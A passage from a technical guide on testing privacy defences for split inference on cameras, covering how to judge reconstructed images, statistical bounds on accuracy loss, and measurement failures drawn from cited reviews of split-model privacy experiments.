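Segmentation mAP measures how closely the objects a model identifies and outlines in the recovered image match those in the original. A score of 60.2% means an attacker can usually tell what was in front of the camera and where. It doesn't show whether a face belongs to the right person or a licence plate has the right digits. LPIPS doesn't show this either, because it averages over the whole image and a plate may cover only a small part of it.

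The generator has to invent any detail that the features don't record. Suppose they record that a car has a plate but not the characters on it. A decoder that blurs missing detail leaves a grey smear, while a generator may draw a sharp plate with another car's number. The sharp picture reveals no more about the real plate than the smear does, although it looks like a much worse leak. It may still do harm if the attacker believes it.

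Checking a recovered image against the features doesn't show whether its details are real, because an invented detail can fit perfectly if the features contain no information about the real one. Perera and colleagues ran each recovered image back through the on-device network and compared the result with the features the attacker had received. The distance was 0.053 with DISCO and 0.052 without it, so the images fit the features about equally well in both cases.

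The flow-matching attack produces a new picture from the same features with each random draw, so the owner can check whether the draws agree. If ten draws show ten different licence plates, the attack hasn't recovered the plate. If they all show the same one, the owner should compare it with the original, since the generator may tend to produce certain shapes whatever the features. The most direct test is to run plate or face recognition on the recovered images, as Azizian and Bajić did, and count the correct answers.

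An owner should also train a classifier to predict the private attribute directly from the defended features, because they may still identify the person even if the reconstructed image is poor or invented.

### Checking the utility budget

A measured loss of 2.0 points doesn't show that a defence stays within a two-point budget. The owner should run the same test images with and without the defence, and count how many right answers it breaks and how many wrong answers it repairs. With $b$ broken and $r$ repaired answers among $n$ images, the estimated loss is $(b-r)/n$, and for large samples the one-sided 95% upper limit is about

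$$\frac{b-r}{n}+1.645\cdot\frac{\sqrt{b+r-(b-r)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose a defence breaks 3% of 10,000 answers and repairs 1%. Then $b=300$ and $r=100$, so the loss is 2.0 points. The square root is 19.9, which adds 0.33 points, so the upper limit is about 2.3 points. The true loss could well exceed two points, so the owner has not shown that the defence stays within the budget. If the defence had broken 283 answers and repaired 117, the loss would have been 1.66 points and the upper limit just under 2.

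Comparing answers image by image, with and without the defence on the same images, measures the accuracy loss much more precisely. If the owner instead measured 80% accuracy on one set of 10,000 images without the defence and 78% on a different set with it, the upper limit on the loss would be about 2.9 points. The extra uncertainty arises because one set may be harder than the other.

To pass the test, the defence needs a true accuracy loss somewhat below the limit. If it makes 2.5% of answers go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points, and the owner needs about 8,600 images for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 2 points. The images should show separate scenes, because 10,000 consecutive frames at 25 frames per second cover less than seven minutes and would show the same few visitors.

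An owner without labelled images can measure the share of answers that change when the defence is applied. The loss of accuracy can't be larger than this share, although it may be much smaller. In the example, at least 4% of the answers change, which is twice the net loss.

Classes and groups need their own limits on accuracy loss, because a small group can lose much more accuracy than the overall figure shows. Even if the defence breaks no answers in the test, the owner needs at least 149 images from a group to show that it breaks fewer than 2% of that group's answers. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per class, enough to show at best that the defence breaks fewer than 5.8%. The owner then has to collect more images, combine related classes, or accept a looser limit for each class.

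If the defence must pass in every group, the owner can test many groups at the 95% level without making each limit stricter. A defence that exceeds the limit in any one group then has at most about a 5% chance of passing overall. However, testing more groups makes a good defence more likely to fail in one of them by chance.

Every task that uses the features also needs its own limit on lost accuracy. A server may use one set of features to detect people, count them and notice that somebody has fallen, and a defence tuned for detecting people can ruin fall detection. *DRAG* reports how much accuracy is lost on ImageNet classification with DISCO and NoPeek, but CLIP and DINOv2 are general-purpose networks. Losses of less than two points on ImageNet don't establish how much the defences would reduce performance in image search or captioning.

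### When the measurement itself fails

A test can go wrong even if the owner follows all these steps. In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, Politis and Pappas (2026) re-examined the records of four sets of experiments and two related security claims to see which conclusions still held. The experiments concern split training, in which the device also sends gradients to the server, and these leak information of their own. The cases all come from one research programme, and Politis and Pappas chose them knowing the results, so they illustrate what can go wrong but can't show how common such errors are.

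One set of experiments on 19 versions of a split language model required 24 probes, which are small attacks that each try to read one property from what the server sees. A probe qualified if it found a signal known to be present and found nothing when labels were assigned to the data at random. Only 4 of the 24 qualified, so the other 20 had not been shown to work.

The other 20 probes could not show that any version was private. But the four that worked found leaks in 13 of the 19 versions, and those findings are valid. The remaining six versions failed for other reasons, such as losing too much accuracy.

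The same two controls are easy to run on a camera. First, the attack should succeed on undefended features. Second, a decoder trained on features paired with the wrong images should do no better than always guessing the average image.

**Labels shifted by one token.** In another set of experiments, the evaluators paired the features of each token with the identity of the next token. A low score then seemed to show that an attacker couldn't recover the input, but it actually measured how well the probe predicted the next token. Testing undefended features from an early layer would probably have exposed the mistake, because a good attack recovers nearly every input token there, while predicting the next token is much harder.

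**Average loss can miss a large drop in accuracy on answers.** The same review found one model whose loss on new text had risen by about 0.034 nats, which was within the permitted limit and meant that the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 3% on a geometric average. Yet the share of answer tokens it predicted correctly fell from 34.8% to 18.2%. Answers may make up only a small part of the text, so a large drop on them can have little effect on the average. These figures come from a single saved model, but they are reason enough to test whether a defence stays within its limit on the answers that users need.

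An average over several sessions can hide one in which a defence fails. Politis and Pappas pooled three sessions of a defence that multiplies the features by a secret rotation, and found that an eavesdropper recovered 3.71% of tokens. The rates for the individual sessions were 5.73%, 3.65% and 2.34%. With a limit of 5%, the defence would pass on the pooled rate even though one session exceeded the limit. The result also doesn't show any protection against the server, which has the key and can undo the rotation.

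A test should allow the attack to use everything the server has access to. One defence mixed decoy rows with the real text. Probes given only the features stayed within their limit, but the server also received gradients, which were exactly zero for every decoy. In each of nine training runs, this difference separated the real rows from the decoys in all 4,096 inspected frames. Inference sends no gradients, but the server still has access to many frames of one scene, the positions of any zeros and its own answers.

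A low estimate of the mutual information between inputs and features does not guarantee that a defence works, because the network used to make the estimate may have learned badly. A common method trains this network to tell matching pairs of inputs and features from mismatched ones, which in theory gives a lower bound on the true information. For example, a device that sends one of 256 equally likely symbols in the clear reveals 8 bits, but a network that always outputs 0 gives an estimate of 0.

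A badly tuned attack can make a defence look safer than it is. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer retested nine defences against attacks that reconstruct a model's training images. They changed little more than the attack's loss function and a learning rate, which they raised tenfold. According to Politis and Pappas, the measured leakage on the face dataset FaceScrub was between 1.16 and 6.59 times as high as before. These defences protect training images rather than features in split inference, but a camera owner can also underestimate leakage by running a published attack with its default settings, so the attack deserves as much tuning as the defence.

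Politis and Pappas sort every claim into one of five categories, which an owner could also use to record the outcome of a test:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Breach | A working attack exceeded the threshold |
| Non-detection | A working attack stayed within the threshold, under the conditions tested |
| Undetermined | Some required attacks were missing or had not been shown to work |
| Invalid | An error meant that the test measured something else |
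| Out of scope | The claim covers an attacker or a use that nobody tested |

By these rules, AdvFace's low SSIM scores show only that decoders trained on undefended features failed to reconstruct the images well. Claiming that it also resists an attacker who retrains on protected features would require a test that nobody has run yet.
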